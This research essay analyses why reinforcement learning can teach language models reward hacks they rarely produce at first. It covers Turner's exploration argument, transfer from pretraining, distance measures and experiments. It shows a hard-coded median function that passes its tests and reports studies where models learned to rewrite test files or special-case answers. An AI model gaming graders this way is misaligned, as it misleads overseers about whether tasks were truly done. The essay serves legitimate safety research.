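# Exploits that language models rarely produce but already understand

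## The exploration argument and the reply to it

A large language model is a neural network that writes text one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. In pretraining, the first stage of training, developers run an enormous body of text through the network and adjust its weights, the billions of numbers that determine what it computes, so that it gives a higher probability to the token that actually came next. Nobody labels the text for truth or usefulness. But to predict the next line of a bug report, or of a story about a student who cheats, the network has to learn a good deal about bugs and cheating. A pretrained model therefore ends up with a very wide range of ideas, including some about behavior that its developers would never want from it.

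Developers then make the model useful, partly by training it on examples of good answers and partly by reinforcement learning, in which the model makes attempts and the kinds that score well become more likely. Reward can only strengthen something the model has actually done. Some people find this reassuring, arguing that if a dishonest or extreme strategy almost never comes up during training, training will almost never teach it. Their critics reply that a model can already understand a strategy it very rarely uses, so that rewarding something similar leads the model to use it.

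### How reward changes a language model

Researchers treat the model here as a policy, meaning a rule that gives each possible output a probability, given a prompt. Write π(y | x) for the probability of output y given prompt x. A training step starts with a prompt, say a programming problem, and the trainer samples several rollouts from the policy. A rollout is one complete attempt at the task, including any reasoning the model writes out along the way. A grader then gives each rollout a reward. For code the grader is often just a set of unit tests, small checks that run the program on known inputs and compare the results with known answers. Finally an algorithm nudges the weights so that rollouts with above-average reward become likelier and the rest become less likely. In its simplest form the nudge from one rollout is

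    Δθ = η · (R(y) − b) · ∇θ log π(y | x)

where θ stands for the weights, η for a small step size, R(y) for the reward, and b for a baseline, commonly the average reward in the batch. The last factor is the direction in which to move the weights so as to raise the probability of y fastest.

Suppose the model makes eight attempts at a hard problem and one passes. With a reward of 1 for passing and 0 for failing, the baseline b is 1/8. The update raises the probability of the passing attempt with a factor of 7/8 and lowers the probability of each of the other seven with a factor of 1/8. If all eight fail, R(y) − b is zero for each attempt, so the weights don't change, even if a ninth attempt would have passed.

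### An exploit in a few lines of code

Nothing in that formula depends on how a rollout came by its reward, which leaves room for exploits. An exploit, or reward hack, is a behavior that earns reward without doing the intended task. The standard example in programming is special-casing: writing code that returns the expected answers for the known tests instead of solving the problem. Say the task is to write a function that finds the median of a list of numbers, and the tests are these two:

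```python
assert median([3, 1, 2]) == 2
assert median([4, 1, 3, 2]) == 2.5
```

An honest solution sorts the list and takes the middle, averaging the two middle numbers if it has to:

```python
def median(numbers):
    s = sorted(numbers)
    n = len(s)
    return (s[(n - 1) // 2] + s[n // 2]) / 2
```

A special-cased solution has the answers written into it:

```python
def median(numbers):
    if numbers == [3, 1, 2]:
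        return 2
    if numbers == [4, 1, 3, 2]:
        return 2.5
    return 0
```

Both functions pass the tests and earn a reward of 1. Given the list [10, 20, 90], the honest one returns 20 and the special-cased one returns 0, but no test covers that list. The exploit has no advantage here because computing a median is easy. It gains one when honest attempts mostly fail and the expected answers are visible, because then the only rollouts that score above the baseline may be the ones that special-case the tests.

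So a lot depends on whether such a rollout ever occurs. An exploit's base rate is how often a model produces it before the training in question begins, and the comforting argument relies on this rate being low.

### Turner's argument

The usual source of the exploration argument is Alex Turner's 2022 essay *Reward is not the optimization target*, published on LessWrong, an online forum where people have long debated AI risk. Turner, who did his doctorate on reinforcement learning theory, disputed the common assumption that a capable enough agent trained by reward will come to care about reward above all and will take control of whatever delivers it. People in the field call this wireheading.

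Some theorems support the assumption by showing that certain learning algorithms must converge on the policy that collects the most reward. Turner's example is value iteration, an algorithm that keeps a table with an estimated value for every state the agent could be in, and repeatedly passes value back from each state to the states that lead to it. If a distant state has a huge reward, then after enough rounds that reward affects the estimated value of the agent's current state. Turner imagines that the reward is cocaine on the other side of the world. Under value iteration, you end up traveling there to take it.

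Real people mostly don't try every action. "Your learning algorithm doesn't force you to try drugs," Turner writes, and he thinks the same holds for any realistic machine. An AI that tried every action at least once would quickly destroy itself, so general-purpose agents will not explore that way. They will not explore wireheading either, so the theorems do not apply to them. Turner does not put it this briefly, but the underlying principle is that reward never reinforces an action the agent never tries.

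The update formula supports his argument. Averaged over many rollouts, each possible output contributes to the update in proportion to its probability, because that is how often it appears. An exploit with a probability of one in a billion has about one chance in a thousand of appearing at least once in a million rollouts. If it does not appear, the reward it would have earned does not affect training.

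Turner also argues that reward strengthens whatever the network is computing when the reward arrives. If a person trains a robot by pressing a button whenever it puts trash in the can, the computations that get stronger are presumably about trash. The robot may later come to model the button correctly, and may even predict that pressing it would make further pressing more likely, but no reward has strengthened a tendency to act on that prediction. Turner also considers the case in which the robot bumps into the button early on, while exploring, and reward reinforces the bump. He advises keeping the button away from the robot until it can model what pressing would do. By then, he expects, a robot that cares about trash will foresee that pressing the button would turn it into one that doesn't, and so won't press it. This advice is reasonable for buttons but harder to follow with unit tests,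 because a test works by running the model's code.

The general exploration argument goes further than Turner's essay, though, so it would be unfair to attribute all of it to him. He was writing about wireheading, which is different from special-casing. A program that looks up the answers is an unintended solution to the task, and whoever or whatever wrote it need not have cared about reward as such. Turner insisted on this difference in December 2025, after people had begun asking him whether all the test-gaming by language models had proved him wrong. The general argument is that reinforcement learning will not find *any* strategy that the model almost never samples. It relies on Turner's step from "never tried" to "never reinforced", which applies to any exploit. He also left the case of pretrained language models open, writing that starting from one changes the agent's initial computations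 "in a way which I have not yet tried to analyze."

### Stepping stones

If the limit were absolute, reinforcement learning would be of little use for hard tasks, because early random attempts at them nearly all fail. Trainers usually get around this with a series of stepping stones, which are intermediate behaviors that the model does sample, that earn reward, and that make the next behavior in the series more likely. For example, a robot that will never stack two blocks by chance may well touch one. If the trainer rewards touching, the robot starts to touch blocks all the time, and some of those touches turn into grasps, which the trainer can then reward.

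Trainers of language models do something similar when they choose how difficult tasks should be. *We need to RL less*, an online essay about the side effects of heavy reinforcement learning, quotes the rule of thumb that the best training tasks are at the edge of the model's competence, where it will probably fail in one try but pass in 64. A model that succeeds once in 64 attempts on average has about a 63% chance of at least one success in a batch of 64, and one success is enough for a useful update. As the model improves, the trainer moves on to tasks that used to be too hard.

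A model can also reach an exploit through small steps. For example, it might write a general solution that is right except on one awkward input, then add an `if` statement to handle that input. Human programmers do this every day, often with good reason. The tests pass, which reinforces the habit. On a harder problem the model adds special cases for three inputs, then ten, until eventually its code contains only special cases and no general solution. Each step was fairly likely given the one before, although the last was very unlikely at the start.

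A defender of the exploration argument can accept this and argue that training will not reach an exploit unless a series of rewarded steps leads there, and that developers who find such a series can break it, for instance by penalizing the early patches. That view is fairly hopeful, but it depends on the intermediate steps being necessary.

### The reply on LessWrong

A reason to doubt this emerged the same summer, when Turner posted a question on LessWrong on 11 August 2022. He described a huge pretrained network, embodied as an agent in the world, that you train by watching it on a webcam and pressing a reward button whenever something it does makes you smile. He asked what would go wrong. Turner knew the stock answers, that the AI kills you and presses the button forever or that it paralyzes your face into a smile, but he found neither obvious.

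One commenter argued that a model can learn from pretraining, without any exploration, that pressing the reward button yields more reward than doing what the humans want. GPT-3, OpenAI's language model from 2020, would give that answer if asked. On this view, exploration only has to lead the model at some point to act on an analogy between its own situation and its training text about reinforcement learning and AI disasters, and to be rewarded for it. The argument applies especially to widely discussed scenarios. People had been writing about machines told to make humans smile for years before anyone trained GPT-3, so the task would not be new to the model.

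The objection to this was that a model can predict that pressing the button gives reward without its policy being motivated by that reward. The objector compared this to how people can know that their brains have a reward center and do some kind of reinforcement learning, and still not care primarily about reward.

The reply was that a prediction can turn into an action without any initial motive. A language model acts by continuing text. Given its surroundings and past actions, it assigns some probability to being in the famous make-humans-smile setup, and in a natural continuation of text about that setup, the machine goes for the button. So the model occasionally outputs an action aimed at the button. That action earns high reward, so the update makes it more likely, and training eventually produces a model that presses the button. More generally, the actions available for reward early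 in training are mostly things a language model would write anyway, and few resemble the random movements of an untrained robot.

This answers perhaps half of the objection. It shows how knowledge could affect behavior, but the action still has to occur, so it doesn't really escape Turner's principle. In this account, pretraining raises the base rate of exploits, but a model still won't learn to use an exploit whose base rate remains too low. There is also still a gap between knowing and doing. In EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking*, two models fine-tuned on examples of exploits each found about 35% of a set of new ones when asked to look, but one of the two exploited in fewer than 5% of cases when it wasn't asked.

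Turner once argued that reward-seeking would have to take hold early in reinforcement learning, before the agent could know what reward was. He withdrew this argument in December 2025 because language models already have the concept of reward when reinforcement learning begins, so training can reinforce it. He still predicts that reinforcement learning will not spontaneously turn a model into an agent that puts reward first.

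### The reply in four premises

The thread didn't explain how a model could learn exploits that are too rare to turn up in training even with pretraining's help. The full reply claims that a model can learn them because rewarding one behavior also reinforces others.

1. *The model already has the ideas that make up the exploit.* Special-casing needs very few: that a grader will run the program on particular inputs, that the right outputs are there to read, and that an `if` statement can return a constant. Programming text is full of all of these, and of complaints about people who combine them. There is also some evidence that text about exploits can affect behavior directly. Hu, Wright and colleagues, working at Anthropic, trained models on documents that discuss a tendency of Claude (the company's own model) to reward hack, without demonstrating any hacks, and this could push the rate of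 reward hacking up or down. They present the work as preliminary.

2. *Rewarding one behavior changes others that share its representation.* If a policy were a table with a separate entry for each output, reward for one output would leave the others alone, apart from the bookkeeping that keeps probabilities summing to one. A neural network has no separate entries. The same weights serve many behaviors, and an update made for the sake of one of them moves the rest, a side effect that goes by the name of transfer. Turner's essay, oddly enough, contains a good statement of this. If you already run from wolves and then get a fright from a bear, he suggests in a footnote, the lesson you learn may be to run from large furry animals, because learning goes more easily along concepts that are already there.

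3. *Training often rewards something conceptually near the exploit.* "Near" needs a measure of its own here, since an exploit can be remote in how seldom it appears and close in what it shares with rewarded behavior. *Reward hacking is becoming more sophisticated and deliberate in frontier LLMs* describes two ways in which this might happen. Rewards are probably faulty on some fraction of tasks, so that training directly reinforces a few exploits there, and the model may then generalize to exploits elsewhere. Training also rewards traits that are useful for honest work, such as persistence and a readiness to try unlikely solutions when nothing better is available, and these may make a model more prone to exploits as well. The first seems the safer bet, because a mild exploit obviously has more in common with a serious one than persistence does.

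4. *The exploit can therefore become common enough to turn up in rollouts.* It does not have to become common in any ordinary sense. Take the exploit with a probability of one in a billion. If transfer lifts it to one in a hundred thousand, a run of a million rollouts will contain about ten cases, and from there reward can work on the exploit itself. That is still a ten-thousandfold rise, however, and nothing in the first three premises guarantees one so large. Transfer could also be weak, or could run the other way if training penalizes a neighboring behavior.

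The conclusion is that training can arrive at an exploit without a graded series of stepping stones, each a little closer to the exploit than the last. The argument still relies on a stepping stone, the rewarded neighbor in the third premise. If the conclusion is right, developers cannot yet rule out an exploit because they have searched for such a series and found none, or have found one and broken it.

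## Three ways to measure how far a model is from an exploit

Whether training rewards something near an exploit depends on how we measure distance, and there are at least three ways to do so. Behavioral distance is how improbable the exploit is under the current policy. Elicitation distance is how much we must change the prompt, or how much fine-tuning (further training on a small set of examples) we must do, to make the exploit common. Conceptual distance is how little the model's internal representations of the exploit overlap with those of behavior that training rewards. The exploration argument is about behavioral distance, and the reply to it is about conceptual distance.

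### Waiting for a rare exploit

Measuring behavioral distance requires a set of prompts and a rule for deciding which outputs count as the exploit. The base rate p is the probability that one rollout on a prompt drawn at random from the set produces the exploit. The distance is −ln p, which is zero for an exploit the model always produces, 6.9 for one it produces once per thousand rollouts, and 13.8 for one it produces once per million.

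Each rollout misses the exploit with probability 1 − p, so N independent rollouts all miss it with probability (1 − p)^N. The chance of at least one occurrence is therefore

    1 − (1 − p)^N

Researchers call the same quantity pass@k when they measure honest successes. *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) defines pass@k as the probability that at least one of k samples is correct.

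Suppose p is one in a million and the trainer samples 256 rollouts per step. The chance that the exploit appears in a given step is about 0.000256, so the first occurrence takes about 3,900 steps on average. The chance that it appears at all in a run of 1,000 steps is about 23%. This calculation assumes that p stays the same while the model trains on everything else, an assumption disputed in the reply to the exploration argument.

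Rare exploits are hard to measure by sampling. If you sample 10,000 rollouts and find no exploit, the true rate could still be 3 in 10,000, since a rate that high would produce no cases about one time in twenty. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes some methods that take less compute. One computes the probability that the model assigns to a particular bad output, which takes a single pass through the network. But an exploit usually has many wordings, so the probability of one wording is only a lower bound on the probability of the exploit. Another method supplies the start of the output and computes the probability of a revealing keyword. This gives higher numbers, but it assumes the model has already reached that point.

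Some prompts are much more likely than others to produce a given behavior, and the highest rates grow fairly regularly as the number of prompts increases, so they can be extrapolated. Forecasts based on 900 prompts came within a factor of ten of the highest rate among 90,000 in 86% of tests on misuse. The variation across prompts also matters for training, because an average rate of one in a million could mean that every prompt produces the exploit one time in a million, or that one prompt in a million produces it every time. If that one prompt is in the training set, reward can reinforce the exploit each time the model trains on it.

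### Why the move itself can be cheap

A long wait suggests that the policy would have to change a great deal to use the exploit regularly. The usual measure of such a change is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence. You take outputs from the new policy, compute the logarithm of how much likelier each has become than it was under the old one, and average. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat. Dymetman (2026), in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*, gives the smallest divergence that will raise a yes-or-no outcome from probability p to probability q:

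    q ln(q/p) + (1 − q) ln((1 − q)/(1 − p))

For p = 10⁻⁶ and q = 1/2, this comes to about 6.2 nats, or 9 bits. The policy that achieves it makes every version of the exploit 500,000 times more likely and everything else half as likely. The natural logarithms of these two factors are 13.1 and −0.7. Under this policy, each applies half the time, so the average is 6.2.

A divergence of 6.2 nats over a 500-token answer is about 0.012 nats per token. To keep the model close to where it started, trainers often subtract the divergence, multiplied by a weight β, from the reward. If the exploit earns a reward of 1 and everything else earns 0, Dymetman's formulas imply that the best policy uses the exploit half the time when β is about 0.07. A larger β would make the exploit rarer. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024) argues that such penalties do not fix rewards with heavy-tailed errors, meaning errors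 that are occasionally enormous.

So the same exploit takes thousands of steps to find but only a few nats to adopt. The average wait grows in proportion to 1/p, while the number of nats grows with the logarithm of 1/p. At a probability of one in a billion, the average wait in the example rises to 3.9 million steps, but reaching a probability of one half takes only 9.7 nats. Similarly, someone trying to open a six-digit combination lock by trial may have to test up to a million combinations, but anyone who knows the right one only has to set six dials. A trainer who demonstrates an exploit gives the model the combination, and if the reply is right, rewarding a related behavior gives the model part of it.

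The divergence between a model and a policy that uses an exploit does not reliably give the number of samples needed to see the exploit. Chatterjee and Diaconis (2015), in *The sample size required in importance sampling*, found that estimating averages under one distribution with samples from another takes roughly the exponential of the divergence between them, provided the logarithm of the probability ratio stays close to its average. Suppose the model uses the exploit with probability p = 10⁻⁶. For a policy that always uses it, the divergence is −ln p, or 13.8 nats, and the rule correctly gives a million samples. For a policy that uses it half the time, the divergence is 6.2 nats and the rule gives about 500 samples, but only about one in 2,000 batches of that size would contain the exploit. The rule fails in this case because the logarithm of the ratio is either 13.1 or −0.7, never close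 to its average of 6.2.

*Is a Good Foundation Necessary for Efficient Reinforcement Learning?* (Foster, Mhammedi and Rohatgi, 2025) separates the number of rewards a learner needs from the number of samples it has to draw. In the paper's simplified setting, an algorithm that deliberately seeks out informative outputs can learn from few rewards, but the number of samples it has to draw still grows with the coverage coefficient, up to a ceiling set by the penalty. The coverage coefficient is the largest factor by which any output is likelier under the best policy than under the original one. Better exploration can therefore reduce how many outputs need grading, but the algorithm still has to draw enough samples to find the exploit.

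The figure of 6.2 nats is also a minimum, and a real network may exceed it. Dymetman argues that networks tend to settle on a few outputs because that is easier than raising the probability of all the successful ones evenly. In a toy example with nine successful sequences, strong pressure for reward put 97% of the probability on one of them. If an exploit has a thousand equally likely versions and the model ends up using only one, the figure is 20.7 nats instead of 13.8.

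How quickly a model moves toward an exploit during training also depends on the algorithm. When one rollout in 256 succeeds, the standard estimate averages over all 256, so the success gets a weight of about 1/256. *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* proposes averaging over only the successes, which gives it a weight close to 1. The larger weight helps a model learn honest solutions to hard problems, and it would presumably help it learn a rare exploit too.

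### How little it takes to bring an exploit out

Elicitation distance is the size of the smallest intervention of a given kind that raises an exploit to a target rate, say one half. The kind of intervention chosen must have a size. Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* describes two common kinds, which are prompting a helpful-only model (one without the usual training to refuse) and fine-tuning a model on the specific task.

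One way to measure the size of a fine-tuning change is to count the weights being trained. *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* reports that training just 10 to 100 randomly chosen weights could recover up to half of the performance gap between a pretrained model and a fully fine-tuned one. Recovering 95% of the gap took thousands to tens of thousands of weights, which is still a tiny fraction of a network with billions.

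A small number of weights or examples could still carry a lot of information, though. Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, propose counting the information itself. Before the model trains on each example, you record its loss, which is how surprising it found the right answer. After training, you measure the average loss on new examples and subtract it from each of those earlier losses:

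    EDL = Σᵢ (ℓᵢ − L_test)

Here ℓᵢ is the loss on example i just before the model trains on it, and L_test is the finished model's average loss on new examples. The sum, called excess description length, estimates how many bits of useful information the model learned. Random labels give a value near zero, because nothing the model learns from them helps it predict the labels of new examples.

This lets researchers separate eliciting an ability from teaching one. A test score before training can't do that, because a model that has the ability but isn't using it may score just as badly as one that lacks it. Donoway and colleagues also explain how one example can be enough to elicit an ability. If a model already knows 1,024 rules that might apply to a task, an example that fits only one of them removes ten bits of uncertainty about the rule, even if the answer in it is just yes or no. *Bits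 That Count* reports that when real models already had an ability, a few bits in a single example were often enough to bring out a large part of their best performance. Teaching a new ability to a similar level took orders of magnitude more bits.

Those experiments tested abilities such as arithmetic and reading comprehension, but the method would suit exploits too. You could fine-tune a model on a few special-cased programs and measure how quickly its loss falls on special-cased programs for other tasks.

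The other tasks are essential because almost any model can copy a special-cased program that appears word for word in its prompt, even if it doesn't understand special-casing. An intervention has to bring out the exploit without supplying it. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) deals with a version of this problem by training models on random rewards. These rewards don't depend on which answers are right, so using a different grader wouldn't change the distribution of possible training runs, and an ability that appears after such training can't have come from the grader.

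Elicitation distance also depends on the method. In *The Elicitation Game*, Hofstätter, Van Der Weij and colleagues (2025) trained models to hide abilities unless the prompt contained a password, then tried to recover those abilities without the password. Fine-tuning worked best. Putting worked examples in the prompt and writing the start of the model's answer both worked reasonably well. Activation steering, which alters the model's internal numbers as it runs, was not effective. So if one method easily brings out an exploit, that is good evidence that the model already had the idea, but the failure of several methods is weaker evidence that it lacks the idea.

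### What it means for two behaviors to share features

Each layer of a network computes a list of numbers, called activations, as the model reads and writes. A feature is a pattern in these numbers that tracks something, such as whether code is a unit test, and can influence what the model writes next. Two behaviors share a feature if the pattern is active in both and contributes to both. The second condition matters because many patterns are active in nearly all Python programs but have no bearing on whether a program cheats.

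Unlike a base rate, conceptual distance is a relation between two behaviors, so the same exploit can be close to one rewarded behavior and far from another. The simplified model that Foster and colleagues use to study exploration gives a compact picture of why this could matter:

    π_θ(y | x) ∝ π_ref(y | x) · exp(⟨θ, φ(x, y)⟩ / β)

π_ref is the output's original probability, φ is a list of numbers describing its features, and training adjusts θ. Two outputs can have the same features even if one was originally a million times more likely. If training makes one of them a thousand times more likely, it does the same for the other, as long as both remain uncommon. An exploit that started at one in a million would rise to one in a thousand, and the average wait in the earlier example would fall from 3,900 steps to about four or five. An output whose features are unrelated to the change would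 not become more likely. This is only a sketch, because a real network's features also change as it trains.

People can only guess φ from a description of the behavior, because their judgment of which behaviors are similar may not match how the network represents them. Programmers often write a stub, which stands in for a slow or unfinished part of a program and returns fixed answers to known inputs. People consider this honest and special-casing cheating, but the code can be nearly identical, and the network may represent the two in nearly the same way. Conversely, people see both deleting a failing test and hard-coding its answer as cheating, but the network might represent the first mainly as managing files and the second mainly as writing a function.

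### The risk of a circular argument

It would be easy to guess which exploits are near after seeing the result. Suppose a trainer rewards small patches for awkward inputs, and special-casing then becomes more common but deleting tests doesn't. Someone could explain that special-casing was conceptually near the patches and deleting tests was far away, but they could have reversed the explanation if the result had been the reverse. If "near" just means that transfer occurred, then the claim that reward transfers to nearby exploits is true by definition, and no experiment could count against it.

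To avoid circularity, researchers can measure nearness before training starts, without looking at which exploits spread. One option is activation similarity. You run the model on examples of the exploit and of the behavior you plan to reward, and average its activations for each. Then you subtract the average for ordinary solutions to the same tasks, to remove what the programs have in common with those solutions. If the two remaining patterns point in similar directions, the behaviors are close. However, a pattern can be active without affecting the model's output. Researchers also have to choose which layer to measure, and choosing it after seeing which exploits spread would make the measure circular again.

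Gradient similarity is closer to what training does. It compares the directions in which the weights would have to move to make each of two behaviors more likely. For a very small update, this comes close to predicting how much training on one behavior affects the other. The prediction isn't circular, because training takes thousands of steps and the directions change along the way, so it can be wrong. Gradient similarity gives little indication of why the directions agree, however. Both behaviors might involve the same idea, or both might involve short answers.

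The easiest method is to write a description of each behavior in advance and have people, or another model, rank the pairs by similarity. These rankings are still guesses about the network, but if the judges commit to them before training, the results can prove them wrong.

Whichever measure researchers use, they would need to compare exploits with similar base rates, some supposedly near the rewarded behavior and some supposedly far from it. If the far exploits increase as much as the near ones after training, conceptual nearness doesn't explain the increase. Training may just have made the model more willing to try odd things.

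### Four hard cases

Special-casing tests is the example that best supports the reply. A model may almost never do it on problems it can solve honestly, so the behavioral distance is large. But a one-sentence instruction should be enough to make a competent programming model do it, and it closely resembles patching code for awkward inputs, which trainers may well reward.

Suppose a faulty grader gives full marks to any program with the word "marmalade" in a comment. The word is very rare in answers about medians, but the elicitation distance is tiny because the model will write it if asked. Nothing else that earns reward has much to do with marmalade, though, so there is no obvious way for other learning to transfer, and the model has to produce the word by chance. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar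 case, in which an arbitrary film quotation was rewarded. Models that never produced the quotation at the start never learned it from an all-or-nothing reward. A short elicitation distance therefore doesn't imply a short conceptual distance.

An undocumented bug is harder to classify. Suppose a test runner reports success whenever a program prints exactly 65,537 characters. No text describes this bug, so a model can't have learned it in pretraining. A capable model would exploit the bug if a prompt explained it, but the prompt would then be teaching the exploit. The model does already know the general idea that graders have bugs. Rewarding milder exploits might make it more likely to look for weaknesses in the grader, which is worrying in itself, but it would still have to find this bug by experiment.

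The last case is an act the model knows well but refuses to do, for example because developers have trained a coding assistant never to delete tests. The act is rare but not necessarily impossible. Jones and colleagues found that prompts which almost always led to refusals could still produce the forbidden answer after enough attempts. Prompting might fail where a little fine-tuning works, so two reasonable measures of elicitation distance would differ. Conceptual distance is also hard to apply here, because the act may share many features with something that training rewards, but some of those features may now lead to refusal. Strengthening them could make the act even rarer.

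### One large departure or many small ones

A base rate of one in a million also doesn't show where in the output the improbability lies. The probability of a text is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the ones before it. The model might have to write one token that it would normally choose once in a million times, after which the rest follows naturally. Or it might have to make twenty choices in a row that each had an even chance, which multiplies out to about the same figure, so the exploit would take about as many samples to appear on average.

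Some evidence on this comes from models solving math problems without cheating. *Sparse but Critical* (Qwen Pilot Team, Alibaba, 2026) compared models' token probabilities before and after reinforcement learning. One training recipe left the probabilities almost unchanged at more than 83% of positions, and a more restrictive recipe did so at more than 98%. The team then had the original model answer competition problems, but replaced a few of its tokens with those chosen by the model trained with the more restrictive recipe, at points where the two disagreed. About 38 substitutions per answer, under 4% of the tokens, raised accuracy from about 8% to 25%, which matched the trained model. Accuracy rose gradually with the number of substitutions, so no single token was decisive. Even where the two models clearly disagreed, the trained model's first choice was usually already among the original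 model's top three.

This looks like a few dozen mild departures, but reinforcement learning doesn't always work this way. *Rebellious Student* (2026) describes a training method that turned some tokens into the model's first choice even though their original probability was below one in a thousand. It did this over ten times as often as the methods it was compared with.

Exploits may differ from mathematics here. Special-casing is probably unlikely mostly because the model rarely decides to do it, perhaps in a sentence of reasoning such as "I'll just return the expected values". The code is easy to write after that. You could check by taking a special-cased solution, with its reasoning, and computing the probability the original model assigns to each token. If one sentence accounts for most of the improbability, then writing that sentence for the model should make the exploit common, and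 transfer only has to affect that one decision. If the improbability is spread over twenty choices, each with a 50% probability, transfer has to affect all of them, but only slightly. Raising each to about 71% would make the whole exploit about a thousand times more likely.

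## Rare behaviors that are learned by sampling alone

To judge whether related concepts help a model learn an exploit, you need to know how quickly it would learn the exploit without them. One useful comparison is an exploit like the "marmalade" comment, which a model can learn only from rollouts that happen to contain it. Reward can still make such an exploit common, and the rise looks sudden on a graph, so a sudden rise is not by itself evidence that related concepts helped.

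### Why the rise is slow and then sudden

Suppose the model uses the exploit with probability p, and earns 1 when it does and 0 when it doesn't. A network computes probabilities from scores that training can raise or lower without limit, so it is easier to follow the exploit's log-odds, z = ln(p/(1 − p)). The average reward is p, and on average training moves z in proportion to how steeply that reward rises with z:

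    dp/dz = p(1 − p)

Here p is the probability of the exploit, and 1 − p is its advantage, the amount by which its reward exceeds the average. *Delightful Gradients Accelerate Corner Escape* (Mei and Osband, 2026) derives the same rule for any number of actions: each action's score changes at a rate equal to its probability times its advantage.

While the exploit is rare, 1 − p is close to 1, so the push is roughly proportional to p and starts out very small. Each push makes the exploit more likely to occur again, so its growth accelerates. If one step moves z by p(1 − p), the exploit takes about 905 steps to go from 0.1% to 1%, another 95 to reach 10%, and only 13 more to reach 50%. For almost nine-tenths of that time, it appears in fewer than 1% of rollouts, and a graph of its frequency looks flat.

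### What a lone success is worth

Most of the experiments below use group relative policy optimization (GRPO), in which the baseline is the average reward in a group of G rollouts for the same prompt. The standard version also divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. With pass-or-fail grading, as *Spurious Advantage Hidden in GRPO* (2026) shows, each success then gets a weight of

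    √(failures / successes)

A lone success among G rollouts therefore gets a weight of √(G − 1), which is about 3.9 for a group of 16. If eight of the 16 succeed, each success gets a weight of only 1. Without the division, the lone success would get 15/16.

GRPO's normalization helps the model learn rare exploits, but less than it might seem. Davis and Recht (2025), in *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?*, found that an idealized GRPO maximizes the arcsine of the square root of the success probability p, while the simplest algorithm maximizes p itself. The push on the log-odds then becomes √(p(1 − p)), so an exploit that is 100 times as rare takes about ten times as long to reach a probability of one half, instead of about 100 times. But the idealization assumes groups large enough to give a good estimate of p. When the exploit is much rarer than one in G, where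 G is the group size, nearly every group contains no example of it, and the model learns nothing about it from those groups. The average push is then about p√(G − 1), which is proportional to p again. For groups of 16, normalization makes this early stage about four times as fast, but its length still grows in proportion to the exploit's rarity.

A large weight on one rollout also reinforces everything else in that rollout. *Learning Robust Reasoning through Guided Adversarial Self-Play* (2026) points out that a single success allows no averaging to reduce the noise. If the only story with the rewarded word also mentions a river, the update makes the model more likely to mention rivers too.

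### Competition from honest attempts

So far, every attempt without the exploit has earned nothing. If honest attempts pass with probability h, the push on the exploit's log-odds shrinks to

    p(1 − p)(1 − h)

On a problem that the model solves honestly 95% of the time, the exploit grows at a twentieth of the speed it would on a problem the model never solves honestly. Suppose all 16 rollouts in a group pass, 15 honestly and one by special-casing. Every advantage is zero, so the model's weights don't change. If only eight pass and one of those is special-cased, all eight get the same advantage, so the seven honest solutions together receive seven times as much reinforcement as the exploit. An exploit therefore becomes more common relative to honest solutions only where honest attempts fail.

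Geodesic, a group that studies how a model's state before reinforcement learning affects the outcome, explored this race in a toy model with three actions. Honest attempts earn an average reward of 0.8, because the model can solve 80% of the tasks, while the hack always earns 1 and the remaining action earns nothing. When the honest action and the hack start out equally likely, the model learns the hack. When the hack starts out much rarer, the model learns the honest action first, but with enough further training it switches to the hack, which is the only way to earn more once honest work is near its maximum reward.

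Learning a rare behavior by sampling alone can take a very long time. *On the Global Convergence Rates of Softmax Policy Gradient Methods* (2020) gives an example with three actions whose rewards are 1, 0.9 and 0.1. If the best action starts with a probability of 5% and the second-best with 1%, training gets close to the best policy within 100 updates. If those two probabilities are swapped, training moves toward the second-best action and needs more than 7,000 updates to leave it. Mei and Osband explain that the worst action keeps the average reward low, so the second-best action still looks better than average, and it is common enough for training to reinforce it at nearly full speed.

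Both examples follow the average update exactly. When Geodesic simulated small samples, runs from the same starting point ended in different places, depending on which actions were sampled in the first few steps. Even from a starting point that was safe on average, a run could produce the hack early and then learn it. These toy models give every action its own score, so reward for one action affects another only through the average. They fairly represent learning without shared concepts, but Geodesic warns that they don't prove language models behave this way.

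Some evidence from language models fits this picture. In *Countdown-Code*, Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026) gave models an arithmetic puzzle and the file containing its test, which the models could rewrite. Only two of eight off-the-shelf models learned to cheat from reinforcement learning alone. The team then took models that hadn't learned to cheat and fine-tuned them on about 15,600 sample solutions, 1.2% of which cheated. These models still almost never cheated when reinforcement learning began, but several were exploiting the test within 100 steps, two of them in more than 80% of attempts at their peak.

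In some models, cheating rose after honest success had stopped improving, as expected from the formula. In others, honest success fell as cheating rose. This is weaker evidence for the formula because an attempt that cheats counts as an honest failure, so the cheating itself could have caused the decline.

### A hidden reward for one word

*Systematic Reward Hacking and Prime Sprints* (2026), from the hosted training company Prime Intellect, contains the clearest test of learning by sampling. It used Llama 3.2 1B Instruct, a small model from Meta. In one set of runs, the model wrote stories about an ancient forest, and a story earned a hidden reward if it contained a particular word that the prompt never mentioned. Each run rewarded a different word and lasted 100 steps of 128 stories.

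| Rewarded word | Stories with the word before training | Steps until half the stories had it |
|---|---|---|
| whisper | 83.59% | 0 |
| forgotten | 7.81% | 11 |
| midnight | 1.56% | 18 |
| ocean | 0.47% | 44 |
| copper | 0.31% | 45 |
| Tuesday | 0.16% | more than 100 |

"Tuesday" had reached 47.7% of outputs at step 100 and was still rising. It has nothing to do with forests, and the model received no reward for writing about other days of the week. So a behavior can go from under 1% of outputs to nearly half without much help from a related rewarded behavior.

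Prime Intellect reports that each doubling of the base rate saves three to five steps when the rate is above 1%, and that the relationship flattens below 1% because the early search takes up most of the time. The flattening depends on "ocean" and "copper", which took almost equally long. Elsewhere in the table, low base rates make more difference. The base rate falls by a factor of about three between "midnight" and "ocean" and by half between "copper" and "Tuesday", and the time more than doubles in both cases. The search also can't have taken long, since a word with a base rate of 0.16% turns up about once every five steps from the start. Most of the delay must come from the slow early growth that the formula describes. "Tuesday" took a little over nine times as long as "forgotten", while the idealized formula gives a factor of eight with normalized rewards and 39 without.

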